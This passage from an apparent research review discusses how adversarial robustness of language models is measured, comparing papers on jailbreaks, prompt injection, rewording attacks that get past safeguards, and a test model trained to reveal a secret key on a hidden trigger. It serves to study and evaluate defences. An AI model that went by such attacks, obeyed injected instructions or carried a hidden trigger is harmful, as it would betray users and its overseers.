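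Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They propose that some research study whether a model can keep to a rule under attack separately from what the rule should be. One test could use a narrow rule, such as a ban on slurs, which is much easier to check than harmfulness in general. Another could score attacks directly on a measurable proxy. A third could train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a hidden input, so that a solution is known to exist, as in the test that Zimmermann and colleagues designed for image attacks.

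Schwinn and colleagues raise the main objection to simple tests, which is that they may draw attention away from real threats. People have found that just rewording a request can get past the safeguards of most leading models, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Deployed systems also add filters and monitoring, which tests of the model alone do not cover.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Rando and colleagues also recommend formal, well-defined problems when the aim is scientific understanding, and they defend work on vague problems mainly where it exposes a clear and immediate danger. Later evidence supports using simple tests to improve search algorithms. In *Claudini*, progress on an easily measured task with no harmful content carried over to prompt injection against a model trained to resist it. This result does not show that a defence that passes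 a simple test will withstand a human attacker with a new idea.

Nasr and colleagues regard jailbreaks and prompt injections as instances of the same problem that researchers have studied for a decade. This is persuasive for prompt injections, because the goal is often exact. For example, checking whether the model sent an unauthorised email is as easy as checking for a wrong label. For jailbreaks, a person can still confirm that a reply is harmful, as Nasr and colleagues did when they checked their successful attacks by hand. One confirmed case refutes a claim that the model never gives such replies. A success rate from an automatic judge is weaker evidence, because it may be above or below the true worst case.
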